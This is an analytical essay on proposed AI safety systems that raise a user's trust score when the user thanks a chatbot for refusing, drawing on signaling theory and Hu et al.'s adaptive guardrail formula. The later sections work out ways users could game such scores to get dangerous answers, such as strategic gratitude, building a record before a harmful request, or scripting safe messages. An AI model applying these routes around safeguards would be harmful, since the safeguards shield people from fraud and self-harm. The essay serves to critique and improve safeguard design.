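# When AI Safety Systems Reward Users for Performing Deference

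## What it means to reward deference

AI chatbots decline some requests because the answer could help someone do harm. A novelist and a fraudster may send the same request, and the chatbot usually can't tell them apart. Some people have therefore proposed safety systems that continually estimate how much to trust each user and answer risky questions more freely for users they trust more. In some versions, a user earns some of that trust by taking a refusal well. Users who know this have a reason to take refusals well whatever they intend.

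Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a con artist in a short story would word an email to trick a bank's customers. The chatbot refuses, the user replies, "Fair enough, thanks for being careful," and the system slightly raises its estimate of the user's trustworthiness. A week later, the user asks for something similar and the chatbot answers. That is the result the designer hoped for if the user is a novelist, but a fraudster could have sent the same reply.

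The estimate in this example is of the user's *standing*, meaning how far the system trusts the user. Users with higher standing face fewer refusals or restrictions. A *standing score*, which some writers call a trust score, is a number that represents standing and changes with the user's behavior. The reply to the refusal is a *display of deference*, meaning visible behavior that shows acceptance of the system's judgment. A display made to gain standing is a *strategic display*, whatever the user actually thinks.

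### Refusals, filters and memory

A refusal is a reply in which a chatbot declines all or part of a request. Developers train the model, the program that generates the chatbot's text, to refuse requests that look dangerous. Zheng, Hu and colleagues point out in *Let Them Down Easy!* that current models learn to refuse potentially harmful requests whether or not the user means any harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safe completion, in which the model declines the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to the rest.

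Companies also place separate software around the model. *Our Approach to User Safety*, a support page from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lists detection models that flag potentially harmful content and safety filters that may block the model's response after a flag. Anthropic may make detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and may lift the extra controls after a period with few or no violations. This is already a blunt form of standing, based on whether users stop breaking the rules rather than on how polite they are.

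A user's standing can last beyond a single conversation only if the system stores something, because a language model works from the text in front of it and a new conversation normally begins without the old one. Some products now carry notes across. OpenAI uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, to add caution. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Within one conversation, the model can read back over what the user has written, and those words can count for or against the user. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that a reason the user gives can make a harmless or a malicious reading more likely even though Claude cannot check it. It adds that after a user has voiced a wish to hurt someone, Claude may stay wary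 for the rest of the interaction, even if the user says it was a joke.

None of these descriptions mentions thanks. Rewarding thanks as a deliberate rule remains a proposal, and no AI company has publicly described a deployed product that raises a user's standing because the user thanked it for a refusal. A model might still respond to a polite tone without being designed to, and only experiments can show whether it does.

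### The two LessWrong proposals

The rule appears in two posts by Anastasia Ellis on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* index dates both to 9 August 2025. The shorter post came first, and Ellis introduces the longer one, *Trust and Context*, as a first attempt at writing for the forum. Both are sketches, without code, data or a trial, and in the shorter one Ellis asks people with more technical experience to refine the idea or reject it. Other researchers have published formulas for a standing score.

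Ellis objects that current safeguards tend either to answer or to refuse, and that a cold refusal can make things worse for someone already in distress. Ellis would rather they respond as a friend would to an alarming question, by first asking whether the person is all right.

Every user starts at zero. The system keeps a separate score for each sensitive topic, such as weapons, fraud, phishing or self-harm, and averages these into an overall score. Ellis wants separate scores so that trouble in one area does not shut a person out of everything. In Ellis's example, an arms manufacturer has shown signs of suicidal thinking, and the system should still answer their professional questions but withhold information they could use for self-harm.

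Averaging reduces the effect of a loss on any one topic, which Ellis does not discuss. *Trust and Context* names nine topics, and if those were the full list, losing nine points on one would lower the overall score by only one. Ellis also wants some conduct, such as talk of deceiving other people, to lower the overall score directly, but does not explain how to make deductions directly from an average.

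In the shorter post Ellis writes the decision as a function of four inputs:

f(T(u,k), Δt, Context(u,r), Severity(k))

T(u,k) is the standing of user *u* on topic *k*. Δt covers timing, including how recently something worrying happened and whether requests are arriving in bursts. Context(u,r) measures how far request *r* departs from that user's normal behavior, and Severity(k) is the harm the topic could do. The output is one of five responses, ordered from most to least open. The model can answer in full, ask the user for context, frame its answer to reduce harm, offer resources such as coping techniques or a route to professional help, or decline with sympathy, which Ellis calls compassionate deferral. If a new user asks something sensitive early on, the model asks for context.

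Ellis gives no weights or thresholds for *f*, so nobody can work out how many expressions of thanks would move a user one step along the range. Ellis also argues that someone who struggled with self-harm five years ago may have changed, but that a user who showed intense distress two hours ago should not get a dangerous answer to a "hypothetical" question, however high their score.

The table below sets out what would move a user's standing, with the reason Ellis gives in each case.

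| What the user does | Effect on standing | Ellis's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals that earlier information went to a use other than the stated one | Falls, mostly on that topic | You pour less for a friend who blacked out last time |
| Mentions deceiving or manipulating others | Overall standing falls | People do not fully trust those who admit to deceiving others |
| Escalates as if in crisis, or departs abruptly from usual behavior | Falls | People take a break in a familiar pattern as a cue for caution |
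| Tries the coping exercises on offer, and returns to them in later crises | Rises, even if the exercises fail | The user is open to calming down |
| Seeks professional help | Rises, most of all directly after the crisis; merely considering help counts for far less | With delay, influences other than the model may explain the decision |
| Uses the model harmlessly over a long period | Rises gradually back to zero | Time shows a real change, which a burst of messages cannot |
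| Reflects honestly on an earlier harmful request | May rise, with great care | Reflection can show insight, but users can fake it |
| Shows understanding or gratitude after a refusal | Rises slightly | The user may never have wanted the information and may have been lashing out in distress |

Bad intentions and emotional distress lower the same score. A user who lies to get a phishing template loses standing, and so does one who breaks down at two in the morning. Ellis focuses mostly on the distressed user, and many of the ways to regain standing make sense only for that person. A fraudster who does a grounding exercise, for example, gains only points.

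The time limit on help-seeking is also odd. Ellis defends it by arguing that the longer users wait to seek help, the less likely it is that the model's suggestion prompted them, rather than on the medical ground that early help may do more good. Somebody whose sister talks them into seeing a therapist two months later therefore earns less for the same appointment. So the proposal rewards users for following the system's advice as well as for getting better.

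Ellis's rule gives credit for understanding and gratitude in general, but the credit for gratitude rests on an example about suicide. A user asks, hypothetically, how to go to sleep and never wake up, and the model refuses. The user agrees that they do not really want that, says they do not know how to cope, and asks what to do. The system can learn something about the user's state of mind from that request for help, but the user never says thank you. The reasoning behind the rule does not apply to a person who asked for a phishing email, wanted it, and can be gracious about not getting it.

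### The safeguards as Ellis states them

Ellis sees the danger for one of these behaviors, reflection. In *Trust and Context*, Ellis warns that it would be "incredibly easy for the user to fake sincere growth or reflection", because a text conversation lacks the tone and manner that might give an insincere speaker away. Designers should therefore work out very carefully how much standing reflection can restore, Ellis concludes. Ellis does not extend the warning to gratitude, though it takes less effort to write than a convincing account of one's own failings.

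Gratitude earns a small reward, which protects the system only if users cannot keep collecting it, and Ellis sets no limit on how often they can. The shorter post calls for slow recovery, topic by topic, and for waiting periods, which would help. It also proposes random checks, a search for patterns across sessions, and hidden rules, which would work only until users figured them out.

Ellis has not decided whether a long stretch of harmless use should be able to raise a user's standing above zero. If standing can never rise above zero, a display of deference can only repair earlier damage, so a user with a clean record gains nothing from it. Otherwise, anyone can build up goodwill before making a risky request.

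The last safeguard is an appeal to human staff. They would interview users who think the system has wrongly withheld something, partly to pick up cues that text leaves out. The wait for an interview could reach two or three months, so a separate team would review urgent cases live. Ellis argues that people take a refusal better from a person than from a model that may have misjudged them. But Ellis also wants staff and the model to flag users who repeatedly appeal on the same or similar topics. Under these rules, users gain a little by giving thanks for a refusal and come under suspicion if they keep contesting it, even though those refused by mistake have the best grounds to contest.

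At the end of November 2025, LessWrong's index showed one point and no comments for each post, although Ellis had asked readers in the shorter one how they would game the system and which countermoves would work. The two posts explain the idea and the reasons for it with unusual openness, but they offer no evidence that it would work.

### Deference, and three ways of showing it

In his influential 1956 essay *The Nature of Deference and Demeanor*, which drew on his observations in psychiatric wards, the sociologist Erving Goffman described deference as the part of conduct that symbolically conveys appreciation of another person to that person. People show it through greetings, compliments and thanks, and also by holding back from things like prying into someone's affairs. Deference also contains a kind of promise about how they will treat the other person in the future. Goffman did not think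 it had to be sincere. People often show more regard than they feel, and observing the forms perfectly can protect a private refusal to mean them. This insincerity does little damage between people, because the forms keep an encounter orderly whether or not anyone means them. But the designer of a standing score needs deference to be evidence of what the user privately wants, and Goffman's account gives no assurance that it is.

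How good the evidence could be depends on how the user shows deference. Saying thanks is the easiest way. It takes a few words, commits the user to nothing and does the user no particular good. If anyone finds it hard, it is the person with a legitimate need, such as a nurse who asked about a dangerous dose for work and must now be gracious about not getting an answer.

A user can accept a refusal by saying so or by dropping the request. Writing "fair enough" takes no more effort than writing "thanks". Dropping the request means going without the answer, and that delay may protect someone who asked on impulse. Ellis calls this protective friction and says the aim is to avoid being the tipping point in a moment of crisis. Ellis also concedes that the user can still find the information through Google or in a textbook, neither of which uses a trust score. The user may therefore give up little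 by dropping the request, and the chatbot can't tell how little because it has no record of where the user went next.

Using the resources a chatbot offers can help users even if they do it only to regain standing. A breathing exercise may still calm them, and seeing a therapist may still do them good. But the chatbot has only link clicks and users' own accounts as evidence, even when the resource involves months of appointments. To confirm that a user is in therapy, Ellis would have the model look for passing mentions of techniques the therapist taught. The model could also look for users who say they have to leave for a session, go quiet for a while and come back to talk about it. A user can fake all of these signs and regain standing without attending therapy.

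## Theory: when a thank-you tells the system something

People can fake most signals, but a signal can still be informative if faking it is more trouble than it's worth to those who would want to. Economists worked out when this happens by studying job applicants. Their reasoning also applies to a chatbot that has just refused a request and has to interpret the user's reply. It is easiest to follow for a single encounter, leaving aside how users might build up standing over many conversations.

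### What a display has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers who cannot observe an applicant's ability might infer it from the applicant's education. Spence uses "signal" only for characteristics that applicants can change at a cost, which excludes fixed ones such as age. Costs include time and psychological strain as well as money. In Spence's main example, education does not make anyone better at the job, but it can still indicate ability if it costs able people less.

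In the example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an abler worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the abler worker one half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least L units of education and 1 to everyone else, so workers only have reason to get exactly L units or none. A less able worker who gets L units ends up with 2 − L, which is less than the 1 available without education if L is above 1. An abler worker ends up with 2 − L/2, which is more than 1 if L is below 2. If the employer sets L between 1 and 2, only the abler workers get the education, and the employer has judged both groups correctly.

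This is a *separating* outcome, in which different kinds of people behave differently and so reveal which kind they are. In a *pooling* outcome, they behave alike and the observer learns nothing. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) also describes partial separation, in which both kinds of people send the same messages but at different rates, so the observer can do better than guessing but can't be sure.

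With a standing score, the reward is whatever the rise in standing is worth to the user. A display separates users if

cost to well-meaning users < reward < cost to ill-meaning users

because only people who mean well will then find it worth making. The two groups may value the reward differently. A fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars from a phishing email may want the answer more than a novelist does, and the display then has to cost the fraudster more than that larger reward.

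A thank-you fails this test because it takes almost no effort from either group. Any reward large enough to get a novelist to say thank you is also large enough to get a fraudster to say it. Changing the size of the reward does not help, since a larger one attracts both groups and a reward of zero gives neither a reason to act.

A nurse with a real need may even find it harder to be gracious about a refusal than a fraudster who expected one. Saying thank you would then have a higher signaling cost, in Spence's broad sense, for the nurse. A reward of just the right size would separate the two, but only the fraudster would say thank you.

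Designers could ask for a harder display, but its difficulty would have to fall in the right range, and there may be no such display. Spence illustrates the problem with workers who can get either one unit of education or three. One unit is too easy to deter the less able, and three are too burdensome to be worthwhile even for the abler. Among the displays a chatbot might reward, opening a helpline link takes about as much effort as typing "thanks", while months of therapy would be more trouble than any answer is worth to most people who do not want therapy. A long written reflection might fall in between, though it takes much less effort now that a chatbot can write one.

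A display can also separate people by a trait other than the one the designer cares about. Spence notes that a signal may work for one type of job and not for another, because the effort it takes may be related to one ability and not the other. Breathing exercises could be an example. Ten minutes of them may relieve somebody who is open to calming down but be unbearable for somebody set on self-harm, so completing them gives some evidence of a user's state of mind. But a novelist and a fraudster would probably find them equally tedious, so completing them would not help tell the two apart.

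Even a display that passed the test might leave well-meaning users worse off. In Spence's model, signaling can leave abler workers better off than if the employer paid everyone the same average wage, but only if the less able are a large enough share of the population. Their share has to exceed the abler workers' cost per unit of signal divided by the less able workers' cost. If 5% of refused users mean harm, a display would have to be more than twenty times as hard for them as for everyone else. Otherwise the well-meaning majority would do better if the system treated everyone as an average user. This assumes that the system becomes gradually less open as the average risk rises. On a topic such as weapons, a 5% risk might lead the system to refuse everybody, and well-meaning users would then have more to gain from a way to stand out, even a burdensome one.

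Spence also describes an outcome in which everyone gets the education, so it doesn't help the employer tell applicants apart. The employer assumes that anyone without it would be a poor worker, so all the applicants get it, and the employer never meets one who would disprove the assumption. Thanks could become a similar formality, which users keep up only because leaving it out looks bad. In Spence's model, employers eventually see how well the people they hire can work, and they revise their beliefs after each round of hiring. The operator of a chatbot rarely finds out what a user did with an answer, so if the operator wrongly believed that thanks showed good intent, there might be little evidence to correct the mistake.

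### Messages that cost nothing

A thank-you takes almost no effort, so it resembles what economists call *cheap talk*, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. Such messages can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine an employer with a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who would be bored in the easy job if she is able and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she is not. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. If instead the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would claim to be able in either case, and the employer would learn nothing from her claim.

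A refused user who still wants the answer is like the Sally who wants the better-paid job. The novelist and the fraudster both want the system to treat them as harmless, and either can write whatever achieves that. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course: when the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always prefers the same one, messages convey nothing in any equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior.

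*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication between two sides that want somewhat different things. It finds that the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem itself was right.

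The result matters for users in distress, whose interests may partly match the system's. Wolitzky works through a simple version of the model, applied here to such a user with invented numbers. Let *t* be how stable the user is, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The system's ideal level of openness is *t*, and the user's is slightly higher, *t* + 0.1. If the system took exact claims about *t* at face value, users would overstate it by 0.1, so the system cannot rely on exact claims.

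Two vague statements can still be informative when users want more openness than the system does. Suppose they want 0.1 more. Users below 0.3 say they are not doing well, and the system responds with openness of 0.15, the average for that group. Users above 0.3 say they are all right and get 0.65. A user at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so that user has no reason to exaggerate. In general, if users want *b* more openness than the system does, the dividing line between the two statements is at 0.5 − 2*b*. The line reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, and from there on nothing the user says is informative.

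A distressed user's words can be good evidence where a fraudster's are not. In Ellis's example about suicide, the user admits to not coping and asks what to do. The admission is believable partly because it would normally make the system more careful, which someone determined to get the dangerous answer would not want. Under Ellis's rule, the reply also raises the user's standing. This gives a user who wants the dangerous answer some reason to make the same admission, so the admission becomes less believable.

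Refused users can also say useful things about what they need, even if nothing they say about their intentions is credible. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale, and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which good is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a nurse might reply that the signs of an overdose would be enough without the dose. The system could then provide the signs without deciding whether to trust the nurse. Wolitzky doubts that results of this kind are robust, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one of the goods might name that one whether or not it is better.

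### A thousand refused users

These models assume that everyone understands the rule and acts on it, but most people who use a chatbot would probably never hear of its standing score. An invented example shows how much depends on which users know about the score.

Suppose a system refuses 1,000 users, 50 of whom mean harm, a base rate of 5%. At first, no users know that thanking the system improves their standing. Even so, 380 of the 950 well-meaning users (40%) thank it, compared with 5 of the 50 harmful users (10%). Of the 385 users who give thanks, then, only 1.3% mean harm. Thanks is informative in this case, so the system would be right to lower its estimate of the risk when a user gives it.

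Now suppose that some harmful users learn the rule and always give thanks, while everyone else behaves as before.

| Harmful users who know the rule | Harmful users who give thanks | All users who give thanks | Chance of harm after thanks | Chance of harm without thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 385 | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| One third | 20 | 400 | 5% | 5% |
| All | 50 | 430 | 11.6% | 0% |

When a third of the harmful users know the rule, 20 harmful users give thanks, including the few who would be polite anyway. The chance of harm after thanks then equals the base rate, so the signal is worthless. When all the harmful users know the rule, a user who gives thanks is more than twice as likely to mean harm as the average refused user, and everyone who says nothing is harmless. A system that kept rewarding thanks would then give extra trust to the riskier group.

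The signal stops working once harmful users give thanks as often as everyone else, so the break-even point of one third depends on the two rates of thanks and not on how many users mean harm. If 70% of well-meaning users gave thanks without any reward, the signal would keep working until two thirds of the harmful users had learned the rule.

Well-meaning users might learn the rule too. If a third of both groups did, the chance of harm after thanks would be 3.4%, still below the base rate. If everyone did, all 1,000 would give thanks and the chance would equal the base rate of 5%. This is pooling, and Pawlick and Zhu (2015) point out in *Deception by Design* that it leaves the receiver with only prior beliefs to go on. Thanks would mislead the system only if harmful users learned the rule faster than the others. They may well, since someone who keeps asking for phishing templates gets many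 refusals and has a strong reason to study them, while a novelist may get one and forget it.

A designer might hope to detect insincere thanks. Pawlick and colleagues add a detector to their model that gives warnings more often when the sender is deceptive. If both kinds of sender write the same thing, the receiver learns only from the detector. Their model assumes the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong, which fits the fraudster but not the novelist, who would be glad if the system guessed right.

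They also find that detectors built to catch more deception encourage more honesty than detectors built to avoid false alarms. A chatbot with the first kind of detector would wrongly suspect more of the 950 people who meant no harm. It is also unclear what a detector would find in two polite words. Pawlick and Zhu cite research on fake online reviews in which two of three human judges did not do significantly better than chance, and a review contains far more text than a thank-you.

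### Why a professional may not bother

In the invented example, 570 well-meaning users do not say thank you. Some may be annoyed or in a hurry. Others may be experts who think the rest of the conversation already shows that they can be trusted.

Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this kind of silence *countersignaling*. They use it to explain why people with the most to show off often don't, as when the best students leave the easy questions to others. Their explanation works only if the observer has some other information about the person, even if it is unreliable.

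Their example is a job interview. Applicants of low, medium and high ability are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer. Those of medium and high ability have good grades and can mention them for free, but a low-ability applicant would have to lie, at a cost of at least 300. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises high-ability applicants, criticizes low-ability ones, and is equally likely to praise or criticize those of medium ability.

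Suppose the employer assumes that only medium applicants mention their grades. A medium applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who stays silent gets either 900 or 400, depending on the boss's reference, for an average of 650, so mentioning them is better. A high applicant can count on a good reference, so they get 900 by staying silent and only 700 by mentioning their grades. High and low applicants therefore both stay silent, and the employer uses the reference to tell them apart. This works even if the boss gets a quarter of the high and low applicants wrong.

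Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea with two laboratory games that differed only in whether the receiver had this kind of extra information. At first, subjects played both games in almost the same way. As they gained experience, many of those in the high role stopped signaling in the game with extra information, but almost none stopped in the other game.

A toxicologist whose questions show years of training is in a similar position to the applicant with a good reference. Feltovich and colleagues remark that highly respected people may find it demeaning to answer an accusation, and a chatbot's refusal can feel like an accusation. The toxicologist may rephrase the question or leave, while a nervous student thanks the chatbot and apologizes for asking.

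The comparison is imperfect because low applicants in the model find it very hard to imitate medium ones, while a fraudster can imitate the student effortlessly. The employer in the model also knows that the best applicants may be silent. Ellis's rule raises a user's standing for gratitude but doesn't compensate for an expert's silence, so the student would rank above the toxicologist unless the system gave their questions much more weight than their manners. Treating silence as a good sign would not solve the problem, since fraudsters could then say nothing.

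### The case for a small reward

The best defense of rewarding thanks is that very few people would exploit it. Ellis proposes only a slight rise in standing, which may be too small for users to bother finding out about. People are also often more honest than the models assume. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory tests of Crawford and Sobel's theory. As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when their interests diverged from the receiver's, but their messages were consistently more informative than they would have been if everyone were purely strategic. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik cites evidence that many people dislike lying even when it carries no penalty, and adds that dislike to the theory.

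This supports the idea that a user's words can carry information, but the support is weaker for thanks than for other messages. A dislike of lying can deter someone from falsely claiming to be a nurse, but it gives a fraudster little reason not to write "fair enough, thanks," which asserts almost nothing. Fraudsters may also dislike lying less than the average laboratory subject does.

Keeping the reward small has better theoretical support. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ in how they would naturally behave and in how easily they can game a measure. As the stakes rise, their behavior reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about how they would naturally behave. In the invented example, the useful information is the natural difference between 40% and 10%, which a tiny reward might leave mostly intact.

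This works only if the difference exists, which experiments on how people react to refusals would have to establish. The reward also has to be small in its consequences, as well as in points. For a user just below the level at which the system will answer, a slight rise in standing is worth as much as the answer itself. The effort of discovering the rule protects the system only until somebody posts it online, after which anyone can use it by typing "thank you".

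Rewarding the signal also makes it less reliable. In the example, a thank-you initially lowers the estimated chance of harm from 5% to 1.3%, which might justify a large increase in trust. But a large increase would give harmful users more reason to learn the rule, so the designer has to raise trust by less than the evidence seems to warrant.

The defense is therefore most convincing for requests where a wrong answer would do little damage and nobody has much reason to study the system. It is weaker for requests about weapons or large-scale fraud, where a rule could work well for almost all users and still fail with a few determined ones, who could do the most harm and have the most reason to learn how the score works.

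## Theory: building up standing in order to use it

When standing lasts beyond one conversation, an ill-meaning user can behave harmlessly for weeks before making a risky request. A long record should be better evidence than a single thank-you, but only if the user didn't build it to get such a request granted.

### Waiting for a request that is worth the trust

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes what happens when one person must repeatedly decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Since anyone can claim good motives, the other person becomes credible only through actions, by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. Someone with bad motives therefore has a reason to act as a friend would, because each honest act makes the next message more believable. Eventually, they may gain more from a lie than they would lose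 by destroying that trust.

A fraudster can have a strong reason to wait before misusing a chatbot. Suppose they could use its answer today in a scam worth $100, but the system would never trust their account again. If they behave well instead, they might later pull off a scam worth $5,000. Waiting earns more on average if the chance of that later scam is above 2%.

While the stakes are small, then, everyone behaves well, and a clean record doesn't help identify the users who mean harm. It becomes informative once some of those users lose patience. Take the earlier example of 1,000 users, 50 of whom mean harm, and suppose that 30 of the 50 use up their standing on small frauds and get caught. That leaves 20 harmful users among 970, so the chance that a user means harm has fallen from 5% to about 2%. But the remaining 20 are patient and may be waiting for a chance to do more damage. If they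 would do more than about two and a half times as much damage as the average harmful newcomer, a request from a user with a long clean record carries more expected harm than one from a newcomer.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in models of reputation, a player usually builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. They find something similar in their model of espionage. A spy who has secret information waits a while before using it, to appear ignorant, and the target becomes less guarded.

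A chatbot is in a worse position than the trusting party in Sobel's theory, who at least gets something useful while the other person builds a reputation. A supplier who ships a bad batch after three years has still delivered three years of good parts, but a user who spends three years thanking a chatbot has provided nothing except doing no harm in that time. Exploitation ends the relationship only if the victim finds out, and a chatbot's operator rarely does, so a fraudster may keep the standing and use it again.

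### What well-meaning users learn not to say

Reputation can distort the behavior of honest people too. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) starts with a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. A racist would also oppose the policy, so if the scientist advises against it, the policy maker will trust the scientist less on other questions. The scientist therefore has a reason to recommend affirmative action anyway. The adviser in the model wants exactly what the policy maker wants, and values a good reputation only because it makes the policy maker more likely to listen to good advice later.

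In each of the model's two rounds, an adviser receives imperfect information and makes a report. The listener learns the truth after each round, but does not know whether the adviser is honest or biased toward one answer. One of Morris's examples is a financial adviser who may be trying to offload surplus stock onto a client.

Suppose the client thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased. The adviser's information is right 75% of the time, an honest adviser reports it truthfully, and a biased one always says to buy. If the adviser recommends buying and the stock does badly, the client's belief that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 20%. If the stock does well, the belief still falls, to 43%, because biased advisers recommend buying more often than honest ones. Advice not to buy raises the belief to 100% whatever the stock does.

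An honest adviser who likes the stock will therefore lose trust by saying so, even if the advice turns out to be right. Morris proves that if the second round matters enough compared with the first, the first report conveys no information. Making a good reputation more valuable is self-defeating because honest advisers then avoid the suspicious answer more often. The client stops learning much from either answer, and even biased advisers lose their reason to give the suspicious one.

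A user with a standing score may look suspicious for saying that a refusal was wrong, since fraudsters contest refusals too. Under Ellis's rule on repeated appeals, a nurse who expects to need the chatbot next week has a reason to write "fair enough" and look up the dose elsewhere. The operator sees the nurse accept the refusal and doesn't learn that it was a mistake, so a standing score that rewards deference can make the system look more accurate than it is.

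The result depends on assumptions that fit a chatbot fairly well. The listener has to know which way a biased adviser leans, and users with bad intentions nearly always want more openness. The adviser also has to be unable to prove what they know, since a nurse who could prove that the question was for work would not need to worry about sounding suspicious. The distortion is smallest when the question matters most, so a nurse with a poisoned patient would probably argue with the chatbot, while one revising for an exam might not.

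Reputation also has benefits in Morris's model. A biased adviser protecting a reputation sometimes gives honest advice, and the listener gradually learns whom to believe. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice. Similarly, a fraudster who holds back harmful requests to protect a score makes the system safer for as long as the restraint lasts. But this restraint may be weakest among users with the highest scores. In one of Morris's calculations, biased advisers build up their reputation when it is middling and lie most of the time when it is very high, because one more report will hardly change it.

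### A standing score in detail

Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, give formulas for the kind of system that Ellis only sketches. A guardrail is software that checks the messages going into and out of a model. In their example, an ordinary guardrail always refuses a police officer who needs to know how a crime works, because it applies the same rules to everyone. Their guardrail gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1. It answers safe requests as usual, but answers a sensitive one only if the user's score reaches a threshold, which can vary with the request and the kind of user. Users with higher scores also get more detailed material from a database arranged by sensitivity.

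The score combines a history score, based on how the user has behaved, with a credential score, based on what outside organizations say about the user. The history score is

(a + w·IC + 1) / (a + n·b + 2)

where *a* is the number of safe messages the user has sent and *b* the number of unsafe ones. The penalty *n* makes an unsafe message count for more than a safe one. With no messages and no consistency term, the formula gives 0.5.

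Both counts favor recent behavior, because a message loses weight exponentially as it ages and the system counts only a fixed number of the latest messages. Hu and colleagues want trust to fade over time and to be easier to destroy than to build. People seem to treat advisers in a similar way. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* reports experiments in which people formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

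The remaining term, IC, measures how closely the user's current message resembles their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* sets how much this matters. The system represents each message as a list of numbers and compares the lists, so an abrupt change of subject lowers the score. But IC measures similarity, not good conduct, and a user can maximize it by repeating "thank you". If *w* were 1, a user who had sent only identical safe messages would have a perfect score, however few they had sent.

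For the credential score, a third party such as a university rates the user, and the system multiplies the rating by how relevant the user's field is to the request. A chemist gets less credit for a question about burglary than for one about chemistry. If several organizations supply ratings, the system averages the results, giving more weight to organizations with more authority, to those whose ratings agree with the user's history, and to those that report more favorable facts about the user, which may include job title, reputation and even family background. With only one organization, the weights cancel out and the score is the rating multiplied by the relevance.

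The two scores are then combined as

total = η × credential score + (1 − η) × history score

where η is the weight on credentials. If the credentials come from a top-ranked authority, η is 1 and the history score drops out. If they come from a low-ranked one, or if the history score is below a set minimum, η is 0 and history is all that counts. Between these extremes, a better history score increases the weight on credentials. Good behavior can therefore matter most for the users about whom the system has the least outside information. The designers can compensate by setting a higher threshold for them.

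### What the tests measured

Hu and colleagues tested the guardrail with 520 harmful prompts from public collections and 3,000 safe ones. For high-trust users it allowed 97.53% of sensitive questions in the user's own field and 0.83% of those outside it. GPT-4 allowed 27.16% and 3.07%, even though the researchers had set up every system to recognize these users as experts. Llama Guard, an existing filter, allowed 96.30% and 89.94%.

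These large differences mainly show that the guardrail can match a question to a profession. The researchers could not get real user data and made up the profiles, so the test included no real people trying to raise their scores. They also removed parts of the credential score one at a time to see what each contributed, but did not test the rest of the formula this way. Without the measure of relevance, for example, the share of interactions that got the most lenient treatment rose from 61.11% to 78.33%. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the history score, the part users can raise by being pleasant.

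### How many polite messages it takes

The history score is easier to follow with aging and consistency left out:

(a + 1) / (a + b·n + 2)

In a demonstration on a hazardous chemistry topic, Hu and colleagues set a threshold of 0.8 for less critical information and 0.95 for the most dangerous details. They do not publish a value for *n*, so the table is based on the assumption that an unsafe message counts five times as much as a safe one.

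| Unsafe messages on record | Safe messages needed to reach 0.8 | Safe messages needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 18 |
| One | 23 | 113 |
| Two | 43 | 208 |

Hu and colleagues' formula gives "fair enough, thanks for being careful" the same credit as any other safe message, although they do not propose rewarding thanks. Three such messages would raise a new user's score from 0.5 to 0.8 if the score depended on history alone. Ellis's rule at least makes the reward for gratitude explicit, whereas here it is a side effect of counting messages.

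The penalty means a user must send more safe messages to get a harmful request answered. The published formula counts the current message toward the score along with the earlier ones. If the system updates the score before deciding whether to answer, a user planning one harmful request needs to send 23 safe messages first. If it decides before updating, three are enough. Every further harmful request requires another 20 safe messages at the 0.8 threshold, or 95 at the higher one. This might discourage someone typing by hand, but a short script could send 20 pleasantries in a minute.

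The penalty can also fall on the wrong person. A fraudster who sends 20 thank-yous for every harmful request will keep a score of about 0.8. If a nurse asks only about work, but the filter wrongly marks one in 20 of these questions as unsafe, the nurse's score will settle at about 0.79. With a threshold of 0.8, the fraudster can get answers that the nurse can't.

### Users who mix harmless and harmful requests

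Hu and colleagues anticipate users who hide harmful requests among harmless ones, and reply that each sensitive request lowers the history score, so a user who keeps making them gradually loses access, even with safe messages in between. They illustrate this with a simulated user who has weak credentials and mixes harmful and harmless requests. The worked formula supports their reply when the mixing is clumsy, since someone who alternates safe and unsafe messages ends up with a score of about 0.17. But it does not stop a user who sends 20 safe messages for each unsafe one, or who sends all the safe ones first.

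A user with a long record can send even more unsafe messages and keep a high score. Without aging, a user with 500 safe messages would still score above 0.8 after 24 unsafe ones, and above 0.95 after five. Aging prevents this buildup. If every message lost 10% of its weight each time the user sent another, the total weight of safe messages could never exceed 10, and the history score could not rise above 0.92 without the consistency term. But penalties age as well. Under the same rule, a new user whose first message was unsafe would need only 14 safe messages to reach 0.8, instead of 23. The published version ages messages by elapsed time, so a penalized user's score could also drift back toward 0.5 while they sent nothing.

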